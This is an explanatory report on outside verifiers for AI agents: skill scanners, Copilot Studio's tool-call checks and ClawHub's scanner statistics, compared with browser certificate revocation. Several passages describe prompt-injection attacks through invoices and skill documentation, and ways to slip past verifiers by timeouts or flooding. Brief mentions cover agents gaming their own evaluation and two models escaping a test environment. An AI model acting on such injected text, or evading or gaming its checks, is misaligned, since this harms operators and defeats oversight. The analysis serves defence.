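# The risks of relying on third-party services to judge what is safe for AI agents

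## What it means to hand a safety judgment to an outside service

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running code, calling online services or sending messages. It often encounters things its owner has never looked at, such as a piece of software, a website or another company's agent. Increasingly, an outside service, called a verifier, judges whether these things are safe. The verifier returns a verdict such as "clean", "malicious", "allow" or "block", and the agent acts on it. Malware scanners, certification bodies and the authorities that vouch for websites are all verifiers in this sense.

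Suppose a small importer tells its agent to pay an overseas supplier's invoice. The agent cannot read the invoice's format, so it searches a public marketplace and finds a skill, a downloadable bundle of instructions, and sometimes code, for doing a task. It installs the skill, reads the invoice, and sends the money through a payment company the importer has never used.

Before installing the skill, the agent can submit it to an outside scanner. Once the work is under way, an outside verifier can check each tool call, meaning each request the agent makes to an outside program or service. *The Verifier Tax* (2026), a study of agents in simulated customer service, uses such a verifier. It receives the agent's plan and proposed action, then answers APPROVE, or REJECT with the number of the broken rule. It always approves searches for a customer's records, but it rejects changes to the database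 until the agent has confirmed who the customer is. A similar rule for the importer might hold back the payment until the account number on the invoice matches the one on file.

The last point comes before the agent deals with the payment company, when the agent can ask for a credential from a body that has vetted it. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Huang, Habler and Sheriff, 2026), a draft specification, proposes three levels of checking, called bronze, silver and gold, so that an agent can demand stronger proof for a riskier transaction.

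### Who is involved

The same roles recur at all three points. The verifier judges something, in this case the skill, the payment order or the payment company. The relying party acts on the verdict, and here that is both the agent and the importer behind it. The importer is also the operator, the person or organisation that deploys an agent and sets its permissions, including whether it must consult a verifier. A gatekeeper decides which verifiers are accepted. This could be the marketplace that picks a scanner for its listings, or the maker of the agent platform that accepts only some certificates.

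If the skill steals data or redirects the money, the people harmed may include the supplier, who goes unpaid, and any customers whose details were in the importer's files. They had no part in choosing the verifier and may never learn that it judged the skill.

One organisation can hold several of these roles. A marketplace that scans its own listings is gatekeeper and verifier at once.

### Why operators ask outsiders

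One obvious reason to hand a safety judgment to an outside service is its expertise. An importer has nobody on staff who can take apart a suspicious file, and even specialists defer to others with better data. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues website certificates, faced early demands to refuse them to fraudulent sites. Aas (2015), in *The CA's Role in Fighting Phishing and Malware*, explained that such an issuer sees too little of what websites contain, whereas Google and Microsoft crawl the web constantly and employ dozens of people to find malicious pages. So Let's Encrypt, itself a verifier, relied on Google's list, checking it before issuing each certificate until January 2019.

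*Look Before You Leap* (2026), a paper on checking agents' actions before they run, observes that "a human cannot audit every action of a fast agent". Checks after the event can miss damage, since a test passes if it doesn't cover the part that the agent damaged. A payment can be hard to reverse, so a machine has to check it before it goes through.

There is also more material than any one operator can review. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) analysed 35,878 agent skills. A shared verifier can efficiently examine each skill once and give everyone the result, but any mistake it makes also reaches everyone.

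The reason most specific to agents for using an outside service is that it is independent of the agent. An agent that judges a skill by reading its instructions is exposed to whatever they contain, and attackers now write text aimed at agents. Vuksan (2026), in *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads*, describes a campaign that his company, ReversingLabs, attributes to a North Korean group. The attackers wrote documentation for their software packages that was more convincing to an AI coding assistant than to a human developer, and in one case a coding agent added a malicious package to a cryptocurrency trading project. ReversingLabs sells the inspection of such packages, so Vuksan has an interest in the conclusion. Asking the agent to double-check itself helps little. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that an acting model that is the only judge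 of its own work produces correlated errors and has an incentive to rationalise what it has already done.

An outside service does not automatically protect an agent from being misled by persuasive documentation. If the service runs a similar model over the same documentation, it may be misled too. The service adds protection by examining something different, such as the code itself.

### Five ways a verifier can fail

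A verifier can give the wrong verdict, give none, fall under an attacker's control, never perform the check, or favour the party it is judging.

An outside service can wrongly clear something unsafe or wrongly flag something safe. Wrongly clearing something is the more dangerous error. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm AIR got a harmless decoy skill past scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, by the firm's own count, onto 26,000 agents. False alarms do damage more slowly. In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) ran NVIDIA's free scanner over the 107 skills, plugins and configuration sets at a small firm called Workloft. The scanner raised 276 findings that it rated high or critical. None was malicious, and 269 were false positives, some of them on skills that quoted an attack phrase to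 tell the agent to ignore it. The same scanner then blocked nine of ten malicious skills that Workloft had planted. The test was small and used home-made samples, with the scanner's optional language model switched off, so the rates may not hold in other settings. But an operator who must read 269 false alarms to find seven accurate warnings will be tempted to make the scanner less strict, which could let through more malicious skills than the one in ten it already missed.

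A correct verdict can also become wrong if the code later changes. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* (2026), researchers at Zenity Labs found that attackers had cloned existing skills and only later added code to steal credentials. A scan at installation would have examined the version without that code.

Sometimes no verdict arrives because the verifier is offline or too slow, or because an attacker on the network has blocked the request. The relying party must then either fail open, which means letting the action proceed, or fail closed, which means blocking it. If it fails open, an attacker who cannot fool the verifier can get an action through by stopping the verifier from answering. If it fails closed, the importer's payments stop whenever the scanner is offline or too slow. A verifier may also be designed to abstain. *Look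 Before You Leap* treats abstention as a setting, which lets an operator trade the share of actions the verifier rules on against the reliability of its rulings.

A compromised verifier is worse than one that stops responding, because it keeps issuing verdicts that look genuine. An attacker may break into the verifier, or the agent being evaluated may corrupt the process. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes agents that change the object under evaluation, or select evidence that makes a wrong action look successful. Trusted components tend to be targets. Vuksan recounts that in July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment through an unknown flaw in a package proxy, a component that fetched software for them. The proxy issued no verdicts, but like a verifier, it sat inside the security boundary because people trusted it.

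A verifier may also issue its approval without checking anything. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of TRUSTe, later TrustArc, which awarded privacy seals to websites. The company claimed to verify their privacy policies but often did not. The paper also cites evidence that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Economists call this adverse selection, since the businesses with the most to hide have the most to gain from a seal that is easy to get. A milder problem is that an honest certification may leave out a check that readers assume it includes. Vuksan notes that AIUC-1, a prominent certification standard for AI agents, makes it optional to scan model files for malicious content, so an agent could hold the certificate honestly even if nobody had scanned its model files.

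A verifier can also fail because of its incentives. Chan and colleagues warn that certifiers may be "captured", meaning that they come to serve those they are supposed to check. The party being judged often chooses and pays the verifier, so a strict verifier risks losing the customer to a lenient one. In a related point about website certificates, Aas observed that an applicant refused by one issuer can go to another, so the protection is only as good as the worst issuer that browsers accept. Capture is hard to detect from outside because a captured verifier's verdicts look like any other verifier's.

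### How a browser decides to trust a website

Since the 1990s, web browsers have relied on outside organisations, called certificate authorities (CAs), to confirm who controls a secure website. A CA does this by issuing a digital certificate. The process depends on digital signatures, which are numbers that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check.

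1. The website's owner creates a private key and a public key, and asks a CA for a certificate.
2. The CA checks that the applicant controls the site's name, for instance by asking for a particular file to appear on the site. It then signs a certificate that binds the name to the public key.
3. When a browser connects, the site sends this certificate and proves that it holds the private key. It usually sends an intermediate certificate as well, because CAs keep their most valuable key, the root key, away from daily use.
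4. The browser follows the chain of signatures. The intermediate's key must match the signature on the site's certificate, and the root's key must match the signature on the intermediate.
5. The browser looks for that root in its root store, the list of CAs that a browser or operating system trusts. It also checks the name and the dates, and that nobody has blocked the CA. If a check fails, the user sees a warning.

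A certificate chain ends in a root certificate, which carries only the signature of the CA that owns it, as IBM's *How certificate chains work* explains, so the CA is vouching for itself. A browser trusts the root certificate because the browser's maker put it on a list of trusted roots. Google Chrome's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) sets out what Google requires of a CA and leaves the decision to include one to Google's "sole discretion".

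A CA can revoke a certificate, which means withdrawing it before it expires. The web has struggled most with missing answers when checking for revocation. Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the open-source project behind Chrome, says every existing method has gaps: lookups time out, attackers on the local network can block them, and the lists of revoked certificates can approach 100 megabytes. Google prefers to make certificates expire so soon that revocation hardly matters.

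People want to extend the web's certificate system to agents because it lets two parties who have never met establish each other's identity in a fraction of a second, and each needs to keep only a short list of trusted roots. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, already markets an identity service for agents as running on "the same infrastructure that secures the web". *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) proposes dedicated authorities for agents. Researchers have also proposed registries that would tie an agent's actions to a human owner. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues for that link on legal grounds, because when an agent causes harm, a court must first be able to find out whose agent it was.

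### Identity claims and safety claims

A website certificate is an identity claim that a key belongs to a particular name, while a scanner's "clean" result is a safety claim, which is a prediction about what something will do. This difference limits the comparison and affects every approach that can be borrowed from the web.

According to Aas, the basic certificate ties a key to a domain and gives no information about the site's content, reputation or safety. Stricter certificates don't provide that information either. The CA/Browser Forum's *Guidelines for the Issuance and Management of Extended Validation Certificates* (2026), written by CAs and browser makers, require the CA to establish which legal entity runs the site. But they state that such a certificate focuses on identity and "not on the behavior of the Subject", and that it offers no assurance that the business is honest, obeys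 the law or is "safe" to deal with. The bronze, silver and gold levels proposed for agents have the same limit, since even gold gives only stronger proof of who the other party is and no proof of good conduct.

People often mistake identity claims for safety claims. Browsers long displayed a padlock beside the address of any site with a valid certificate. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Chrome is ditching its browser security warning*, Google said it found in 2021 that only 11% of study participants understood what the padlock meant, and that nearly all phishing sites had it too. Google replaced the icon in 2023. An agent instructed to deal only with certified companies could make the same mistake faster and send a payment as a result.

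The gap is wider for agents than for websites. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung point out in *AI Identity* (2026) that the same model can respond differently to the same input, so a credential that correctly identifies an agent cannot guarantee its next action. The agent itself can also change. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) lists among its threats an attacker who alters the tools an agent can use but leaves its identity credentials untouched, so every signature would still be valid.

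The difference also affects what counts as a mistake. If a CA gives a certificate for a bank's website to someone who does not control that site, it has broken a rule (this is called mis-issuance), and anyone with the certificate and the facts can show it. It is harder to show that a safety verdict was a mistake. When a scanner clears a skill that later steals passwords, the scan may have been careless, or it may have included everything a competent scanner could have done that day. Chan and colleagues add that meaningful guarantees may not be technically possible for some properties of agents, in which case a certificate would only create a false sense of security.

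So a valid certificate can show the importer that the agent has reached the payment company it meant to reach, but it was not designed to show whether that company will pass the money on.

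## Microsoft Copilot Studio: what happens when the verifier does not answer

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's product for building custom AI agents, which companies use for jobs such as answering customers and processing invoices. Since September 2025, operators have been able to connect these agents to a verifier that judges each tool call before it runs, a feature Microsoft calls external threat detection. The verifier can be Microsoft's security product Defender, another company's service or one the operator has built. If it doesn't answer within one second, Copilot Studio by default lets the tool call run.

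### One tool call, step by step

In an example from Microsoft's guide for developers, a user asks an agent to email a customer. The agent asks which one, the user names John Doe, and the agent looks up his address. It then plans to call a tool that sends email, with the right address in the "to" field but hacker@evil.com in the BCC field, which other recipients cannot see.

Before the email goes out, Copilot Studio sends the verifier a description of the planned call. It includes the user's latest message, the recent chat, the results of earlier tool calls, the agent's stated reason for choosing this tool, and the exact inputs. It also identifies the agent, the user and their organisation. The verifier replies with a true-or-false value for whether to block the action and can add a reason, in this case that the BCC field contains a forbidden address. Copilot Studio then stops the agent and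 tells the user. If the verifier had allowed the call, the email would have gone out and the user would have seen no sign of the check.

Microsoft's Defender researchers describe a case closer to the importer's. A finance agent automatically processes everything sent to a company's invoice mailbox. An attacker sends what looks like an invoice, with hidden instructions to search the company's internal documents and email back the results. The agent adds the search to its plan, and Defender blocks it before it runs. This is an illustration, not a test, so it doesn't show how often Defender would succeed. By the time Defender checks the request, the attacker has already fooled the agent, and ordinary access controls would not stop the search because the agent has permission to search those documents.

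### When no answer comes

Microsoft said in its launch announcement that if no response arrives in time, the agent "assumes approval and continues". The developers' guide has the same rule. According to the setup page for administrators, however, they can use "Set error behavior" to keep the default, "Allow the agent to respond", or select "Block the query". This setting covers late answers as well as errors. Yet further down the same page, Microsoft states without qualification that the tool runs as planned if no decision arrives within one second.

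For an operator who has chosen to block, only one of these statements can be true. *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, the manual for a service from the security company CrowdStrike that can act as the verifier, says that Copilot Studio applies whichever behaviour the operator has configured when the one-second limit runs out. The statement that the tool runs regardless is probably left over from the launch version, since the launch announcement didn't mention a choice. An operator who depends on blocking should still test it, for instance by connecting a dummy verifier that waits two seconds before answering and checking whether the tool runs.

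It is also unclear whether the feature is finished. Microsoft released it as a public preview, a label it uses for features not meant for production use. In a notice reposted by the IT company itelio, Microsoft promised general availability on 10 December 2025. That date slipped, and in late June 2026 Microsoft's release plan listed only "Jun 2026", without the full date it shows once a feature is out. Microsoft (2026) then moved its Copilot Studio roadmap elsewhere and stopped maintaining the old plan, so the plan cannot show whether the feature is finished.

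A verifier can also stop working for commercial reasons. Microsoft announced that from 1 July 2026, Defender's protection for agents would require a new licence called Agent 365. For customers who already used Agent 365's own real-time protection, any rule set to "Block" would stop blocking that day until they defined it again. The notice seems to contradict itself about Copilot Studio. It lists real-time protection among the features that customers without the licence will lose, but it also says that nothing changes for customers who continue with the existing Defender arrangement and that they need take no action. If the second statement is wrong, an administrator who relied on it could be left with agents that nobody was checking.

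### What an "allow" covers

Even when CrowdStrike's service answers quickly, it may have checked less than the operator assumes. Copilot Studio sends it everything, including the conversation and the agent's reasoning, but CrowdStrike analyses only the tool's name and inputs. That is enough to catch hacker@evil.com in a BCC field, but it may not be enough if the importer asks the agent to pay one supplier and a hidden instruction makes it pay another. The second account number can look ordinary, and only the conversation would show that the importer never asked for that payment.

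CrowdStrike does not scan what a tool returns either, because Copilot Studio calls the verifier before a tool runs, not afterwards. If the agent opens a document that contains hidden instructions, the verifier can check the request to open it, but the text then reaches the agent unexamined. Copilot Studio includes the text in its next request to the verifier, as an earlier tool's output, but CrowdStrike does not analyse that part and can detect the attack only from the agent's next action.

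Some of CrowdStrike's rules are meant to alter data, for instance by removing sensitive details, rather than block the call. Copilot Studio accepts only "allow" or "block" for the whole call, so when such a rule finds a match, CrowdStrike reports the match and allows the request unchanged. An operator can also connect CrowdStrike without a policy, in which case it keeps a log but applies no detection rules. The user therefore sees the same thing whether an action went ahead because CrowdStrike found nothing wrong, found something it could not change, had no rules to apply, or answered too late.

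This check can expose private data to the verifier. For the importer, this could include a supplier's bank details, the text of an invoice and whatever the staff had typed that morning. Microsoft warns in its announcement that operators cannot customise what Copilot Studio shares, and that the verifier may store or process the data outside their region. CrowdStrike logs the latest message, the conversation history and the tool inputs unless the operator restricts the log to metadata. Even then, Copilot Studio still sends CrowdStrike everything, including the full conversation, which CrowdStrike does not take into account in its verdict.

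### What a small failure rate means

Suppose, for illustration, that an operator's agents make 50,000 tool calls a day and the verifier responds too late to 0.5% of them. Then 250 calls a day get no verdict in time. If the system fails open, those calls run unchecked. If it fails closed, it blocks them, and since Copilot Studio stops the agent when it blocks a call, up to 250 tasks a day stop.

Failing closed disrupts more work when tasks are long. If a verifier is late for one call in 200 and each task takes ten calls, the chance that all ten answers arrive on time is 0.995^10, or about 95%. Failing closed would therefore stop nearly one task in 20, which makes it very tempting to leave the default in place.

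The average daily risk of failing open looks low. If one call in 10,000 is harmful, the agents attempt five harmful actions a day. If late answers are scattered at random, one of those actions goes unchecked about every 40 days. An attack that needs two unchecked calls, such as one to read a file and another to email it, would get both through about once in 40,000 attempts.

But late answers tend to come in clusters, because services often fail for a stretch after a faulty update or during a surge in traffic. The same average of 0.5% over a 30-day month could come from a single outage of 3.6 hours, with perfect service the rest of the time. During that outage, about 7,500 calls in a row would go unchecked, and a two-step attack would get through every time.

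An attacker could also deliberately slow the verifier's answers past one second by flooding it with traffic. If the verifier takes longer to analyse longer inputs, an attacker might delay its answer to a single call by adding a lot of text to that call. How often the verifier is late in normal use therefore doesn't predict how often it will be late during an attack.

An operator therefore needs to know when the verifier did not answer and which actions were affected. Microsoft promises detailed logs of every interaction with the verifier, and an operator should make sure that these distinguish a time-out from an approval. According to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*, if an administrator has not connected Microsoft 365 to Defender, Defender still blocks suspicious calls, but the alerts do not appear in its portal.

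### How browsers faced the same choice

Web browsers had this problem long before agents did. When a thief copies a website's private key, the certificate authority (CA) can revoke the site's certificate, but browsers need a way to find out. For years, they used the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to query the CA each time they received a certificate. The CA replied with a signed statement of whether the certificate was still valid. Browser developers had to decide what the browser should do if no reply came.

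Nearly all browsers failed open, which their engineers called "soft-fail". ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post by the Chrome engineer Adam Langley, gives two reasons. Hotel and airport networks often make users log in on a secure page while blocking all other traffic, including queries to the CA, so a browser that insisted on an answer could not get past the login page. Such a browser would also block every site that depended on a CA's servers if those servers went down. In ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), Langley added that if browsers failed closed, attackers could take down many websites by attacking one CA's servers.

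But failing open often let attackers bypass the check. To use a stolen certificate, an attacker must first intercept the victim's traffic, perhaps by running a fake Wi-Fi hotspot, and an attacker who can do that can usually block the OCSP query too. Langley compared the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash" because it works 99% of the time, but not when anyone needs it. The checks also slowed browsing, with a successful query in 2012 taking about 300 milliseconds at the median and nearly a second on average, and each query revealed to the CA which site a particular user was visiting. Google planned to turn off the checks in Chrome, and by 2014 Chrome no longer made them by default in most cases.

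GRC, a small American software company, disagreed, arguing in *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* that browsers should fail closed. Firefox offered this as an option, and GRC reported that it had used it from the start without "a single problem". That is fair evidence that CAs' servers were more reliable than browser makers feared. It doesn't answer Langley's point about attacks, because attackers had little reason to knock out those servers while most browsers carried on without a response.

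Chrome replaced the checks with a CRLSet, a list of revoked certificates that Google compiles and sends to every copy of Chrome. This is harder for an attacker to defeat than a live query, because keeping a certificate off the victim's list means blocking every update from the time of revocation onwards, not just one request. The list also let Google react quickly to emergencies such as DigiNotar, a CA that attackers had broken into. GRC criticized the list too, because it left out most revocations. Langley, replying on ImperialViolet (2014), did not dispute this. Google had hoped that CAs would label the important revocations so that it could send only those, but they mostly hadn't.

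### Complete lists and shorter lifetimes

A complete list took another decade. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) describes how Firefox now stores every revocation among the certificates in public logs. An ordinary list of these would take up about 300 megabytes, and browsers would have to download it repeatedly. Mozilla compressed the list so that a user downloads about 300 kilobytes a day, with an update every 12 hours. By Mozilla's count, which compares its own product with a rival's, Chrome's lists were twice that size and held about 1% of revocations, or 35,000 of four million. Google had hoped to pick out the important revocations, but this failed because, by Mozilla's figures, around half of all revocations carry no reason, and the reasons that CAs do give are often ambiguous.

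Because Firefox consults its own copy, it never has to wait for a CA or tell one what the user is reading. The median time to set up a secure connection also fell from 56 to 40 milliseconds as Firefox went from not using CRLite to using it for about 80% of its revocation checks. Mozilla turned CRLite on for all desktop users in Firefox 137 and planned to drop OCSP for ordinary certificates in version 142. Mozilla's *Firefox Security Privacy Newsletter 2025 Q3* (2025) lists CRLite for Android from version 145.

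CAs have been abandoning OCSP as well. The CA/Browser Forum (2023) made the protocol optional and required CAs to publish lists of revoked certificates instead. Let's Encrypt, the largest CA by number of certificates, shut down its OCSP service on 6 August 2025, when it had been handling about 340 billion queries a month. The main reason was privacy, as Aas (2025) explained in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*. Even a CA that chose not to keep records of who visited which site could retain some by accident, or a government could compel it to collect them. Google Trust Services postponed the end of its own OCSP service to May 2026 because some users asked for more time to adapt (*October 2025*, 2025).

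The other remedy is to let certificates expire sooner. Expiry works even when the CA is offline, because the date is in the certificate and the browser needs only a clock. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), which cut the maximum lifetime, makes this argument. For revocation to protect anyone, several parties must act correctly and in time, whereas browsers already enforce expiry dates very reliably. Of the 30 CAs that voted, 25 were in favour and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted yes. DigiCert, one of the CAs, publishes the schedule:

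| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

Let's Encrypt is shortening certificate lifetimes faster than the rules require. Its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* gives 90 days as the current default and sets a maximum of 45 days by February 2028. Since January 2026, Let's Encrypt has also offered all its users certificates that last 160 hours, a little under a week. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) presents these as a way to depend less on revocation. If browsers miss a revocation, a thief who steals the key may be able to use a 90-day certificate for up to 90 days, compared with at most 160 hours for the short one. Let's Encrypt has no plans to make the short certificate the default, because many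 website owners have not automated their renewals and their sites could go offline within a week.

Short certificate lifetimes amount to failing closed after a delay. Sites with valid certificates keep working if a CA goes offline for an afternoon, but browsers start to reject the certificates if the outage lasts until they expire.

### What agent systems could copy

Agent platforms could copy the pushed list almost directly for skills and software packages. Like a certificate, a particular version of a skill is the same file for everyone, so a platform could send its agents a list of versions known to be malicious. It could compress the list with Mozilla's software, which is free for anyone to use. Each agent would check its own copy of the list, without delay and without telling an outside company what it was installing. The list would supplement a scan rather than replace it, because it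 would miss malicious code that nobody had yet discovered and agents would remain exposed until the next update.

Clearances could expire too. A scanner could clear one exact version of a skill for a week, after which the agent would need a new clearance to keep using it. A brief outage at the scanner would then not stop anyone's work, and agents could not rely on an old verdict indefinitely. The clearance would also stop applying if attackers added malicious code later, as Zenity Labs found them doing. According to the ballot, a certificate describes the facts on the day of issue and becomes less reliable as time passes. A safety verdict probably becomes outdated sooner, because researchers keep discovering new attacks even when the code stays the same.

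In a method called stapling, a website obtains a recent OCSP statement and presents it along with its certificate. The payment company in the importer's example could likewise present a signed statement, no more than a few days old, that its credential was still good, so the importer's agent would not need to contact the issuer. But Langley noted that an attacker can save a favourable statement and reuse it until it expires.

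None of this works for the tool call itself, because nobody can list or clear in advance a payment order that the agent has just written. Copilot Studio needs a live answer from the verifier, and the operator still has to choose between failing open and failing closed if none comes.

A check that fails open is more useful for agents than it was for browsers, because someone who emails a poisoned invoice does not usually control the connection between Microsoft and the verifier and so cannot block the query. Langley made the same exception for signed programs that arrive by email, where a soft-fail check still helps because the attacker must do much more than send a message to defeat it. But the attacker can still flood the verifier, or send the same invoice every day until one arrives during an outage.

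Failing closed is also more acceptable for some agent tasks because they can wait. Most invoices can be delayed an hour, whereas a person waiting for a web page will give up after a few seconds. It makes sense to choose between failing open and failing closed based on the damage an action could do. In Copilot Studio, the administrator makes this choice for a whole environment, a group of agents managed together, rather than for each tool. An operator could use one environment that fails open for agents that only look things up, and another that fails closed for agents that send money or email outsiders.

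A better design would let the system wait. If the verifier did not answer, the system could hold the payment, try again a few minutes later, and refer the payment to a person if there was still no answer. An attacker who flooded the verifier could then delay the importer's payments, but could not cancel them or get a false one through unchecked. Copilot Studio's interface has no such option, since every call must end in "allow" or "block" about a second after the agent proposes it.

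## ClawHub: three scanners that rarely agree

ClawHub is the marketplace where users of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, get new skills. An OpenClaw agent typically runs on its owner's computer, and people connect it to their email, calendars and notes. A skill can usually access whatever the agent can. ClawHub runs several scanners over the skills it lists and then issues its own verdict, so it both controls which skills are listed and judges whether they are safe. It has published the scan results, which show how often the scanners contradict one another.

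### Malicious skills and automatic approval

Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026), an audit by a security company, covered all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. All but six came from what looked like a single campaign. These skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube tools and the like, and told the user to install an extra program, which was password-stealing malware. By 16 February 2026, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills and Koi had counted 824 malicious ones, including some fake security scanners.

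Koi sells protection against such software, and other companies' counts differed widely. Bitdefender estimated that about 17% of the skills it analysed were malicious, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) cites Snyk's count of 76 confirmed malicious payloads among 3,984 skills, or about 2%.

That February, OpenClaw announced an arrangement with VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google. When someone published a skill, ClawHub computed a fingerprint of the files and checked whether VirusTotal had already analysed them. If not, ClawHub uploaded the files for a new scan. The scan included Code Insight, a language-model tool that reads the skill's instructions and scripts and summarises what they do. According to VirusTotal (2026), a tool for skills has to read the instructions because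 the workflow can be malicious even when each file is harmless by itself.

ClawHub automatically approved any skill that Code Insight rated "benign". It left suspicious skills available with a warning and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It also rescanned every active skill daily, in case a harmless one had changed. OpenClaw warned users that "a clean scan doesn't mean a skill is safe" and that the arrangement was "not a silver bullet". But an agent that chooses its own skills is unlikely to act on that warning unless its operator has told it to.

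Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May 2026. OpenClaw deleted them after Unit 42 reported them. Constantin reported that testers have also got deceptive skills past scanners.

### What each scanner examines

By the end of May, ClawHub was using three scanners and a separate judge. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) gives their results for 67,453 skills, the latest public version of nearly every skill on ClawHub on 31 May. Its authors work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners.

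| Scanner | What it examines | Skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Bundled files and web addresses, using about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services | 5,225 (7.7%) |
| Static analysis | Patterns in text and code, such as dangerous commands or exposed passwords | 4,434 (6.6%) |
| SkillSpector (NVIDIA) | Instructions and declared capabilities, for risks such as excessive permissions or undisclosed behaviour | 32,856 (48.7%) |

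A flag here means the scanner rated the skill suspicious or malicious. Koc and colleagues treated a missing or outdated result as no flag.

ClawScan, ClawHub's own review system, gives the final verdict. It used the language model GPT-5.5 to judge 99.6% of the skills. The model receives the three scanners' results, along with each skill's origin and moderation history on ClawHub. It rated 41,743 skills clean, 25,504 suspicious and 206 malicious.

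"Suspicious" is a recommendation to review the skill before trusting it. ClawHub gave this rating to a remote control for Roku televisions, written by a known OpenClaw maintainer, because the skill could also take commands through channels that its description did not properly disclose. IT Brief UK reports that another skill had 173 separate findings from SkillSpector and was still rated only suspicious.

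A skill with a clean verdict can still be powerful. ClawHub cleared a skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer, although SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100. The skill uses the owner's existing login, but this use is openly disclosed and necessary for copying the notes.

### How little the scanners agree

At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, more than half the marketplace. Of these, 29,153 (81.9%) had a flag from only one scanner. All three scanners flagged 468, which is 0.69% of all skills.

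Koc and colleagues measure the overlap between two scanners by dividing the number of skills that both flagged by the number that either flagged. Static analysis and SkillSpector had the highest overlap, at 10.4%. Both flagged 3,511 skills, and at least one flagged 33,779 (4,434 + 32,856 − 3,511).

This figure understates how much SkillSpector and static analysis agree. SkillSpector flagged over seven times as many skills as static analysis, so the overlap would have been only 13.5% even if SkillSpector had flagged every skill that static analysis did. It flagged 79% of them, but it would have flagged about half by chance, because it flagged nearly half of all skills. SkillSpector also accounts for 91% of the skills that only one scanner flagged.

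VirusTotal and static analysis give clearer evidence of disagreement because they flagged similar numbers of skills. They shared only 586, an overlap of 6.5%. If each had flagged the same number at random, they would have shared about 343. On a standard scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, no pair of scanners scored above 0.082.

Scanners also rarely agreed on skills from another marketplace, skills.sh. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 of its skills. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of them, but all five flagged only 33.

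### What a VirusTotal result is worth

An operator needs to know how likely a skill is to be malicious once VirusTotal has or has not flagged it. Taking ClawHub's final verdicts as correct for the moment, the counts are:

| VirusTotal result | Skills | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5,225 | 150 | 2.9% |
| Not flagged | 62,228 | 56 | 0.09% |
| All skills | 67,453 | 206 | 0.31% |

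If an operator's agents install 1,000 skills chosen at random from those that VirusTotal did not flag, the operator should expect about one to be malicious. The chance of getting at least one is 59%. Without VirusTotal, the expected number would be about three, so the scan removes roughly two-thirds of the risk. A large operator will still eventually install a malicious skill that the scan missed.

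A VirusTotal flag makes a malicious verdict about nine times as likely, but it is still weak evidence that a skill is malicious. Malicious skills are so rare that even a small error rate on other skills produces far more flags than the malicious ones do. An operator who rejected everything VirusTotal flagged would turn away 34 other skills for each malicious one. Not all of these would be false alarms, since ClawHub rated 3,228 of the other flagged skills suspicious and 1,847 clean.

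VirusTotal gives almost no help to an operator who also wants to avoid suspicious skills. Among the skills VirusTotal did not flag, ClawHub rated 36% suspicious, compared with 38% of all skills.

A clean result is also less reliable when more of the marketplace's skills are malicious. In mid-February, about 7.7% were malicious by Koi's count. If VirusTotal made errors at the same rates with that share of malicious skills, about 24 in every 1,000 unflagged skills would be malicious, rather than one.

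An agent that picks the most downloaded skill for a job could face a higher risk than these averages suggest, because attackers work to make their skills popular. TechRadar reported that one malicious family had reached 1.7 million downloads.

### Why these are not true error rates

The calculation assumes that ClawHub's automated verdicts are correct, but nobody has checked most of them by hand. Koc and colleagues call them "silver" labels for this reason, and they describe their study as a measure of agreement, not correctness. If both VirusTotal and the judge missed a malicious skill, it counts as clean, and the real number of false clearances is higher than 56.

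The judge also receives VirusTotal's result before giving a verdict. Some of the 150 skills may have received a malicious verdict because VirusTotal had flagged them, which would make VirusTotal look more accurate than it is. The judge gave a lesser verdict to 5,075 skills that VirusTotal had flagged, so it doesn't simply copy the scanner, but these data don't show how much the flag influenced it. SkillSpector raises a similar problem because it also relies partly on a language model, so it and the judge may make the same mistakes.

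A "malicious" verdict from ClawHub doesn't always mean that a skill would harm the person who installs it. ClawHub gave that verdict to a browser-automation skill that advertised ways around websites' bot checks. An antivirus engine has little reason to flag such a tool, so counting it as one of VirusTotal's misses is a bit unfair.

Guo and colleagues tested scanners against labels that did not depend on ClawHub's judge. They assembled 3,944 malicious skills, most of which they generated themselves and ran in a sealed environment to confirm that the attack worked. VirusTotal caught 21.6% of them. At that detection rate, and if malicious skills are as common as ClawHub's verdicts imply, about 2.4 of every 1,000 unflagged skills would be malicious, only slightly fewer than with no scanner.

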